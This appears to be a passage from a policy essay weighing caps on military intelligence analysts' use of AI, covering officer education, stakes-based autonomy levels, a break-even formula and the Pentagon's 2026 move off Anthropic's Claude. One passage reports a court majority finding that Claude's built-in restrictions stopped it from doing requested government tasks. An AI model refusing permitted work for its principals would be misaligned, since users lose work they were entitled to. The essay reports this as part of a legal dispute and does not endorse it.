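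Celestial navigation is also easier to fall back on than analysis. A navigator needs a clear sky, a sextant, a clock and printed tables, none of which depends on satellites. An analyst who can read images unaided still needs the images, so a unit preparing for degraded conditions would have to store recent pictures and reports where staff could reach them without the network, and practise with them. The captains at Fort Polk similarly advise brigades to find out which tools work without a connection and to rehearse planning without them.

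The main weakness of a time-based cap is that analysts can wait it out. If a unit turns its AI off every Tuesday, analysts may do their filing on Tuesdays and save difficult assessments for Wednesday. The unit's supervisor would need to assign demanding work for the period without AI, and someone would need to mark it.

### By career stage: learning the work before getting the tool

In officer education, the argument is about which skills people must show without AI. In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025), a dean at the National Defense University, wants military colleges to teach officers to use AI but also to test them regularly without it. He suggests written exams, class discussions and oral exams at several points in a course, so that students have a reason to do the reading and teachers can see who is falling behind. He compares this to teaching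 children arithmetic before giving them calculators.

He draws on his experience at the Army War College, where students readily questioned their classmates but were strangely deferential to AI. He has also seen students fail the college's oral exams, so the tests do catch some people. But he doesn't compare classes that had AI-free tests with classes that didn't, and passing an oral exam doesn't prove that an officer will still be able to reason unaided five years later.

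James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, replied in Small Wars Journal's *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (2025) that this approach would hold students back. He points out that war college students are around 40 and have worked without AI for almost their whole careers. After about four hours of instruction in AI, his students were using it to summarise readings, challenge their own ideas and build simulated advisers. Several told him it improved their critical thinking. He would have AI teach the basics for two hours a day, with students moving on only when they had shown proficiency. The rest of the day would be for war games and research.

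Lacey's evidence is mostly students' self-reports, which are weak evidence of learning. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between conditions, although their essays did. But Lacey makes a good point about age. A cap by career stage most helps people who have not yet learned the job, so it suits a lieutenant's first analysis course more than a colonel's last year of school. Lacey also relies on proficiency tests, and if students took those without AI, his plan would include much of what Woessner wants.

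Limits on AI are harder to enforce than either of them suggests. In *Change or Just Cheating?* (2026), Devine and Graham, an Army instructor and a recent graduate, report that officers increasingly use AI for essays and exam answers despite attempted restrictions. Some admitted spending more time fooling AI detectors than writing. Air University's *AI Wingman in the Classroom* likewise finds that attempts to ban or restrict AI in higher education have often proved unworkable. Devine and Graham recommend practice both with and without AI, and advise colleges to assume that students will use it anywhere except in a controlled setting such as a supervised exam room.

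Boyce and colleagues found that AI can pass even the War College's oral exam, so instructors can learn little about an officer's ability from polished work done at home. A short supervised test restricts AI only on the day of the test, but it gives students a reason to learn the material however they study. It is also much easier to enforce than a course-long ban.

Australia's armed forces are having a similar debate. David Guthrie, writing on the Australian Army's professional development site, fears that staff who mostly approve AI's work will become "validators rather than thinkers". He calls the effort of working through a problem "productive struggle" and wants the force to protect intellectual rigour as it protects its troops. He supports using AI as an aid and asks how much is too much, but offers no threshold. An article on The Runway, an Australian Air Force site, argues for turning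 senior military colleges into AI-driven "battle labs", where students would help improve the systems. Neither article measures what happens to officers' judgment.

A stage cap also needs a clear end point. If it ends after a fixed number of months, slow learners will get the tools too early and quick ones too late. A test of unaided work would be fairer, provided it covers the skills needed to check a machine's work, such as finding a missing explanation in a report. Analysts would also need to maintain those skills after passing, because a recruit who passes at 22 can lose them by 30.

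### By stakes: more human work where errors cost more

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose adjusting human involvement to the mission and its risks. They set out five levels of autonomy, from software that assists with analysis to systems that direct themselves across complex environments. At the two lowest levels, which include most analysts' tools, people must interpret the output and question its assumptions. At the third, software carries out limited tasks, and people must stop at set points to review the work. At higher levels, human control depends increasingly on how people design, test and authorise the system beforehand.

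Annett and Giordano propose requiring deeper human involvement in high-risk missions and allowing more AI autonomy, with safeguards, in urgent ones. They also want mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, and logs of each decision that others can audit. Their proposal did not include a trial. In the first part of the work, they argue that software increasingly ranks and filters information before people see it, which makes late checkpoints less useful. A rule that sets analysts' use of AI by the stakes would therefore have to apply from the start of the analysis.

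The proposal is hardest to apply when a mission is both risky and urgent. If a radar picture suggests that missiles are minutes away from a city, the risk justifies more human involvement, but there is less time for it. A workable rule would have to settle such conflicts in advance, for instance by letting software direct defensive fire at the missiles while requiring people to build the case for any retaliatory strike.

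Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, wrote an adjustable rule as an equation. In their example, the authority people delegate to the AI (U) changes at this rate:

rate of change of U = 0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ

T is the person's trust in the AI, S is how closely the person's and the AI's understanding of the situation match, and σ is uncertainty in the environment. The example is an imaginary cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the planners must weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians. T starts at 0.40, S at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18, even though the researchers describe the uncertainty as elevated.

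For the first half of the simulated hour, the authority delegated to the AI rose cautiously and the plan stayed just within acceptable limits. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the AI's autonomy, and the AI abruptly lost its authority. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't establish how a real staff would behave, but it illustrates a risk in tying a cap to trust. If staff trust the software too much, the rule gives it more authority, even though a cap is supposed to guard against excessive trust.

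There is also some evidence that professionals already take more care when the stakes are high. In *Who Goes First?*, making radiologists answer first reduced agreement with the AI's flags from 76 to 65 percent for non-critical findings, but only from 67 to 65 percent for findings that needed immediate care. A stakes cap might therefore change little in the cases it is meant for. It would help more if analysts misjudge which cases are critical, as they might with a report that seems routine but later leads to a strike.

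### Alternatives that leave access open

Training analysts about AI is the most obvious alternative, and it is encouraging that the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Woessner would go further than telling students once that AI makes mistakes, and would have them look for omissions and hidden assumptions whenever a discussion involves AI. But Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses about bias did. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on taking advice, describes a training method that reduced bias and made people take more advice. Taking more advice would help an analyst who rejects good advice, but it could harm one who already accepts too much.

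Software designers can also make answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. At Fort Polk, software could link each task it extracts to the paragraph it came from, so an officer could confirm it in seconds. The links would help officers catch wrong entries but not missing ones. When the software estimates what an enemy commander intends, there may be no paragraph to link to.

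*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) makes a related distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Pfaff, who directs research at the Army War College, argues that accuracy scores are a reasonable basis for trusting software with puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle. For mysteries, he wants commanders to judge repeatedly whether the staff and software together present the situation intelligibly, explain it plausibly and adapt when it changes. He gives no score at which a commander should step in. He also wants commanders to decide which judgments people should make themselves, and enforcing that decision would cap AI assistance by task.

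Audits can find patterns that no single analyst would notice. The Fort Polk captains want a named person to validate each type of product and a system for tracking versions. With these and Annett and Giordano's decision logs, an auditor could see whether a validator had approved 200 drafts without changing any. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the drafts were good or the validator had stopped reading them, unless someone had planted errors in some. Audits also give analysts no practice, but they are useful alongside any of the caps because a commander needs records to know whether staff are obeying a limit.

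An independent second analysis provides most of the benefit of a judge-first rule without slowing the first analyst. To be independent, the second analyst must not see the AI's answer, so this still limits AI use for one person per case. In an invented example, an analyst with AI labels 95 of 100 vehicles correctly, a colleague without AI labels 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The colleague would correctly label four of the five vehicles the first analyst got wrong but mislabel 19 that the first analyst got right, so someone would have to settle at least 23 disagreements to correct four errors.

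A unit could reduce that work by giving second analysts only the cases that might lead to a strike and a random sample of the rest. If analysts took turns in the role, each would regularly practise without AI while the rest of the shift kept using it. The person settling disagreements should see both answers without knowing which analyst used AI, since they might otherwise choose based on the software's reputation.

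## When is a cap worth what it costs?

A cap reduces a force's accuracy and speed whenever its AI works, and helps only when the AI fails. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how large that loss is, how much the cap helps when the AI fails, and how often the AI will fail.

### Taller trees fall farther

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation in the same task. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more of one stage of the work or took over a later stage. Software that recommends a response therefore ranks above software that only analyses the situation.

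Onnasch and her colleagues summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Here it could range from −1, if performance got worse with every increase in automation, to 1, if it got better with every increase. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked. When the automation failed completely and people had to take over by hand, the average was −0.34, so people who had been given more help tended to cope worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

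The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared software for gathering and analysing information with software that also helped to choose the action. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 while the software worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests that a breakdown harms planners who receive ready-made courses of action more than analysts who receive sorted evidence. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for where to set a cap.

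Tau also gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so a commander can't use it to estimate how many more errors to expect. Most of the experiments used students, and the experiments measured how people coped soon after a breakdown, not how skill fades over years. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. A theatre headquarters is at least that complex, so a force would need figures from its own units.

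### A break-even rule

A unit that wanted to work out whether a cap pays would need four numbers:

- g, the accuracy the cap costs when the AI works
- r, the accuracy the cap saves when the AI fails
- k, how many times more an error costs during a failure than at other times
- q, the share of cases in which the AI fails

Averaged over all cases, the cap saves q × k × r and costs (1 − q) × g. It pays when the saving is larger:

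qkr > (1 − q)g, which rearranges to q > g / (g + kr)

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that when the AI works, analysts with full help are right 95 percent of the time and capped analysts 92 percent, so g is 0.03. When it fails, analysts used to full help are right 60 percent of the time and capped analysts 80 percent, so r is 0.20. If every error does equal harm, the cap is worthwhile when the AI fails in more than 13 percent of cases. If errors during a failure do five times as much harm, perhaps because failures tend to come under enemy attack, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

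The table gives the break-even share of failures for other invented values, with r kept at 0.20.

| Accuracy lost when AI works (g) | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 13% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

A cheap cap is therefore easy to justify even if failures are rare. An expensive one needs either frequent failures or very costly ones.

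In the experiment with pictures of meals, the loss was about 5 percentage points when the AI worked, and the saving was 19 when it failed. With those values, a cap breaks even at a failure rate of 21 percent, or 5 percent if errors during a failure do five times as much harm.

Those 19 points came from making people think as they made a decision. Nobody has measured how much accuracy a cap saves by keeping analysts in practice for years. If a cap neither preserves skill nor helps analysts catch errors, r is zero and the cap is never worthwhile, however often the AI fails.

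The rule also shows how large r must be for a cap to be worthwhile. With g at 0.03, k at 5 and failures in 1 percent of cases, the cap would have to save 59 percentage points of accuracy during failures, and it is hard to believe any training could do that. With k at 20, it would have to save 15 points, which is possible. Much of the disagreement over caps may therefore be about how much worse an error is in the first days of a war than on an ordinary day.

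A cap that passes this test may still not be the best choice. If a few weeks in a simulator would preserve as much skill as working on live cases without AI, and would harm current operations less, the force should buy simulator time instead.

### Counting the work nobody does

Accuracy per case leaves out the cases an analyst never reaches. In the invented example, suppose the cap also slows the unit, so it finishes only nine cases in ten before the commander has to act. If each unfinished case counts as a miss, capped analysts get 82.8 percent of all cases right when the software works, instead of 92. That raises g from 0.03 to about 0.12.

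The slowdown also reduces the benefit during failures, because capped analysts get 72 percent of cases right instead of 80, so r falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The break-even point rises from 13 percent to about 50 if all errors are equally harmful, and from 3 percent to about 17 if k is 5. Losing a tenth of the work weakens the case for this cap far more than losing three points of accuracy does.

A unit can avoid most of that loss by using the software's unchecked labels for the cases analysts don't get to. If those labels are right 93 percent of the time when the software works and 50 percent when it fails, the break-even points return to about 15 and 3 percent. A sensible cap would therefore specify what happens to the unfinished cases. On a quiet shift they can often wait until morning with little harm, which is another reason to schedule unaided work for quiet shifts.

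*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives an idea of how much speed analysts could lose. It cites an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it accomplishes as much as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the government systems were slower because they lacked features, such as a way to build agents, not because of a cap. But a cap that slowed analysts twelvefold would be absurd for urgent work. In the invented example, capped analysts would reach so few cases that they would get only about 7 percent right during a software failure, while their uncapped colleagues would get 60 percent right with the broken software.

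### Can AI be too accurate?

The break-even rule treats a unit's skill as fixed, but that skill may change as people rely on AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen across a community. In the model, AI that is too accurate leaves people worse off in the long run.

They assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is shared, such as how an enemy's brigades normally get their fuel. Context-specific knowledge is about the case at hand, such as what tonight's convoy is carrying. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, and that people acquire both through the same effort. An analyst who works out what the convoy is doing also learns a little about how the brigade operates, which the whole unit can use.

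Each person is rewarded for getting her own case right. Her contribution to the shared stock is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. When AI gives her good advice about the case, she sensibly puts in less effort. In the basic version of the model, the AI adds nothing to the shared stock, so the stock shrinks as fewer people learn.

In slightly simplified notation, the stock changes like this:

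1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + D

X is the current precision of general knowledge, defined as one divided by the variance of the community's estimate, and X′ is its precision in the next period. L is what people's learning adds, and D is how much the world changes between the two periods, which makes old knowledge less useful.

If X is 4, L is 1 and D is 0.05 (all invented numbers), the right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X′ is also 4. Learning exactly replaces the knowledge that goes out of date. If AI halves learning to 0.5, precision falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles near 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because people have less reason to study a case as their general knowledge shrinks.

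What happens next depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of knowledge, but a community that starts with some knowledge settles at a level above zero. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point below which knowledge and effort both fall to zero, and sufficiently accurate AI causes this collapse from any starting point. Under a further technical condition, there is a best level of accuracy in both cases, beyond which better advice does more harm than good.

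For communities at risk of collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-stage remedy. A regulator first suspends context-specific advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limits the AI's accuracy by adding random noise to its advice. A community that still has plenty of knowledge can skip the suspension, and no limit is needed if the AI's accuracy has not passed the optimal level.

A sensible way to cap AI assistance would be to let analysts search archives with AI whenever they like, but sometimes make them work out the current case themselves. That would preserve the effort that produces shared knowledge in the model, without making the tool worse for everyone. Adding noise to the AI's output would be less sensible, and no commander should do that to a missile warning to encourage staff to think for themselves.

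Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their model is purely theoretical. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that its results depend heavily on an elasticity no one has measured. A value above 4 seems high for analysts, whose supervisors can order them to keep studying. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, similarly says that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

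The critique also objects to the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In one extension of their model, AI helps people pool what they know, and the harm persists as long as this effect isn't too strong. In another, AI generates useful data, and knowledge declines without disappearing. Whether the same would hold in intelligence work depends on what the software finds. If its analysis of ten years of intercepts reveals that a brigade always changes its radio habits before moving, it has added to general knowledge, perhaps more than the analysts would have.

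Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations. In the model, each group of people makes its decisions and is replaced by an identical group, so there are no older experts to teach the young. Real intelligence units have older experts, so mentoring might prevent much of the decline, at least until the last analysts who learned without AI retire.

The model's most practical result may be that better sharing always helps, so a force worried about losing knowledge could start there. For example, connecting the main targeting database to the system that reportedly held an analyst's notes on the Minab site would have added to the shared stock of knowledge without taking away any AI.

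### How often will the AI fail?

Public error rates for military software vary too widely to settle the value of q. The best tool in the third DASH trial produced invalid plans 3 percent of the time, while Maven misidentified 40 percent of objects in 2024. If g is 0.03, r is 0.20 and all errors are equally harmful, the cap would be a waste with the DASH tool and clearly worthwhile with Maven. The DASH figure comes from carefully prepared data and the Maven figure from old software, so neither is a reliable estimate of the error rate an analyst faces today.

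Language models also tend to guess when they lack a sound basis for an answer. A response of "I don't know" sends the analyst back to the evidence, but a guess looks like any other answer. Suppose a model lacks a sound basis for answering 20 of every 100 questions and guesses at half of them. If nearly all the guesses are wrong, about 10 percent of its responses will be errors that the analyst has no warning of. A supplier could halve that share by training the model to guess half as often, and no analyst would have to work unaided.

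Enemy action could raise q suddenly. An article in War on the Rocks about AI and the size of military headquarters advises any force preparing to fight a comparably strong enemy to assume that its data will get worse during the war. Decoy formations and spoofed signals would be enough to make the software report a false picture, even if nobody had tampered with it and it processed its data correctly.

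A yearly average can hide how often a headquarters would lose its network in a war. One day without it per year is 0.3 percent of the time. If an enemy jams the network for two hours a day in the first week of a war, the figure for that week is 8 percent, and that is when mistakes are likely to do the most harm. A force that expects to fight such a war should design its peacetime training around the wartime figure.

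Jamming and deception also call for different skills. When jamming takes down the network, staff know the AI is gone and have to do its work by hand, but when the enemy feeds the AI false data, they have to suspect a problem even though the screen looks normal. A unit can estimate q, k and r separately for each kind of failure and add up the savings, but it shouldn't assume that one exercise prepares its staff for both.

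### What losing Anthropic cost the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon gave up Anthropic, its main AI supplier for classified work, during a war. The company had refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, one day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth set a six-month deadline to phase Claude out. A memo dated 6 March told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The memo offered exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative.

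Accounts of the removal conflict. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier. But the Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until October, more than a month after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter, who told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before the announcement for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Lauren Kahn, who worked on the aircraft experiments, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are "not just plug and play".

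The switch may nevertheless have done little harm. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said it had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Both men have reasons to call the change a success, and neither offered measurements of analysts' accuracy before and after it.

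Analysts never had to work without AI. They had more than seven months' warning and other models to move to. Using several suppliers is a cheaper way to protect against losing a model than capping AI use to keep everyone in practice at unaided work. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the US military, expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

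A supplier's model could also fail without notice. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and found it reasonable to worry that a critical system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

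An analyst can easily notice when a model refuses a request outright, and she can try a second model if she has one. Having several suppliers helps much less if an enemy jams the connection to all of them or corrupts the data they all read. The case for a cap depends mainly on how much it would help analysts cope with those failures.

### An opponent who holds nothing back

Opponents of caps can point out that the harm a cap does depends partly on how fast the enemy acts. If an enemy staff can produce a workable plan in a minute, it may act before a capped staff has finished discussing its first option, and a correct assessment is worth nothing if it arrives after the strike. In the rule, a faster enemy raises g, but nobody can estimate by how much from trials in which the enemy never acts.

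But the same opponent raises q and k by jamming networks and planting decoys, and by timing both for the worst moment. The article in War on the Rocks cites Chinese procurement documents that describe AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among officers. It calls Chinese headquarters an inviting target for deception and advises the United States not to copy them. This is plausible but untested in war, and a force that counted on deceiving them could find the enemy's software harder to fool than expected.

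The competition argument is therefore strongest against limits that apply while staff are making urgent decisions. It is weak against making a recruit read radar images without AI help for her first three months, because that gives an enemy no time advantage.

Some tasks are also beyond any unaided staff, such as sorting the 70,000 data points a second that the US mapping agency was taking in by 2023. Practice at sorting by hand would be useless at that volume if the system broke down, so r is close to zero and a cap on sorting can't be worthwhile. Staff could usefully practise choosing the few dozen sites that matter most and watching those.

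### Smaller staffs

Caps also require more staff. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI should let headquarters become smaller, with more experience per officer. A smaller staff needs less equipment and emits fewer radio signals, which makes it harder for drones and long-range missiles to find. If a cap keeps a headquarters large, people inside it may die as a result, and g should include those deaths as well as misread pictures.

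The article warns that cutting staff carries two risks. Officers may trust polished output they didn't create, and a small staff may be unable to absorb the loss of a network or a section chief in a crisis. It recommends making the deepest cuts among people who produce information and the lightest among those with the expertise to challenge it, and proposes that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters.

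Most of today's experts began by producing the work themselves. A one-year trial would probably look good because its experienced officers would have learned the work before the cuts. To find out whether the design would keep working, the Pentagon would have to follow how the headquarters trained those officers' replacements.

Staff cuts also limit what a cap can achieve. Suppose a headquarters goes from 100 analysts to 20, and each can write five assessments a day without AI. If the network fails, the remaining 20 can write only 100 a day, compared with 500 before the cuts, even if they have kept all their skills. A force that wants to be able to work without AI has to decide how many analysts that takes before it cuts posts, because it can issue a new rule quickly but needs years to train an experienced analyst.

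### Why protect the weaker judge?

The strongest objection to caps is that they may protect a kind of judgment that is no longer worth protecting. AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on some kinds of question. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, when people were worse than the AI at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. If that becomes true of most intelligence work, keeping analysts in practice will preserve a source of error. Some of those errors will kill civilians, and the army would find it hard to explain to their families that it accepted a less accurate method to maintain its analysts' skills.

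There should be no cap if an analyst can't do the job as well as the software and can't tell when the software is wrong, because g is then large and r is zero. Armies have let many skills go because machines did the work better, and few people miss those skills. Appealing to the dignity of human judgment therefore doesn't settle whether a cap is worthwhile.

A less accurate analyst can still be useful if her mistakes are different from the AI's. In the earlier invented example, an analyst with AI and a less accurate colleague without it disagreed on at least 23 of 100 vehicles, including four of the five that the first analyst got wrong. If they disagreed on exactly 23, the first analyst was wrong in 17 percent of the cases where they disagreed and about 1 percent of the cases where they agreed. The colleague should not automatically overrule the first analyst, but their disagreements show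 which cases need a closer look.

A second AI system could do the same job, perhaps more accurately and certainly faster. Its value would depend on whether it made different mistakes from the first. Two language models that learned from similar text and read the same corrupted database may well make the same mistakes, but so may two analysts who attended the same school. A force could find out by giving people and a second system the same set of past cases, some with planted errors, and counting how many of the first system's mistakes each caught.

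### Accountability, deception and surprise

Supporters of caps also argue that a person must answer for a decision to kill, because software can't stand trial or resign, and that it is unfair to hold an officer responsible for a judgment she was in no position to question. This is a good argument for giving her time, evidence and the power to refuse, but a weaker one for a cap. Officers already answer for weapons whose inner workings they don't understand, relying on other people's tests. If independent tests showed that an AI system identified schools far more reliably than any analyst, a commander could responsibly rely on it and answer for that choice. Accountability supports a cap mainly where no such test exists and the officer has to vouch for the particular conclusion herself.

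The risk of deception is a better reason for a cap. An enemy who learns what a widely used system looks for can try the same trick on every headquarters that uses it. A few analysts who look at the raw pictures before consulting the system might notice that the supposed tanks cast no shadows. But people fall for tricks too. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German intelligence that a largely fictitious army was preparing to land at Calais. The case for a cap therefore depends on whether practised analysts catch deceptions that the software misses. Militaries could measure this in exercises where one team builds decoys and the other tries to find them.

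The unpredictability of war is a weaker reason for a cap than it seems. Wars produce events that a model's training data doesn't contain, but human experts also learn from the past. Sherman Kent's office misjudged the Soviet missiles in Cuba partly because putting them there seemed so out of character. A good language model may suggest possibilities that a tired staff would never consider, and models are getting better at unfamiliar problems. People, however, may notice that the question itself has changed, as a planner might when an ally suddenly closes its ports. A force should want both strengths, and it can get them with a cap that sets the order of work, so that the analyst thinks first and then consults the AI.

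### When prediction gets cheap

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give an economic reason to value human judgment more as AI improves. When the price of something falls, the things people need to use with it become more valuable. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, which is of little use without good data and clear judgment. As software offers a larger number of valid plans, a military force has more need of somebody who can say which aims matter most.

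Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that war often lacks both good data and clear judgment, so AI's commercial successes may not carry over. They expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex organisations, and they expect adversaries to attack one another's data and judgment. In the subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgment both an organisational strength and "a strategic liability". If enemies stand to gain by attacking people's judgment, a force has good reason to keep that judgment in working order.

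How far this supports capping analysts' AI use depends on what judgment means. Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article distinguishes prediction, which means interpreting data, from judgment, which means deciding how best to act in line with goals and values. Judgment in that sense belongs mostly to commanders and the planners who advise them. An analyst who estimates whether a brigade will move tomorrow is making a prediction, which AI makes easier. Her more valuable contributions would be deciding which sources to believe and which questions to ask.

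The boundary between human and machine work has also moved since the article appeared in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT. Language models now compare explanations, criticise sources and draft statements of a commander's aims. They may do some of this badly, as Denzel found in Japan, but a force can't assume that people will keep doing all of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make military organisations more complex, whereas the War on the Rocks article expresses the hope that it will let headquarters shrink. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, a force that cuts its staff early may soon need those people to manage the data and settle the disputes that AI creates.

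Even if judgment does become more valuable, a cap may not be the best way to improve it. Bad judgments would do more harm, which raises k and lowers the share of failures at which a cap is worthwhile. But every other way of improving judgment would also become more attractive, including harder exercises, more experienced mentors and feedback on old estimates. A commander with an hour a week to devote to analysts' judgment should compare how much accuracy each option saves per hour, but nobody has yet measured this for most of these options.
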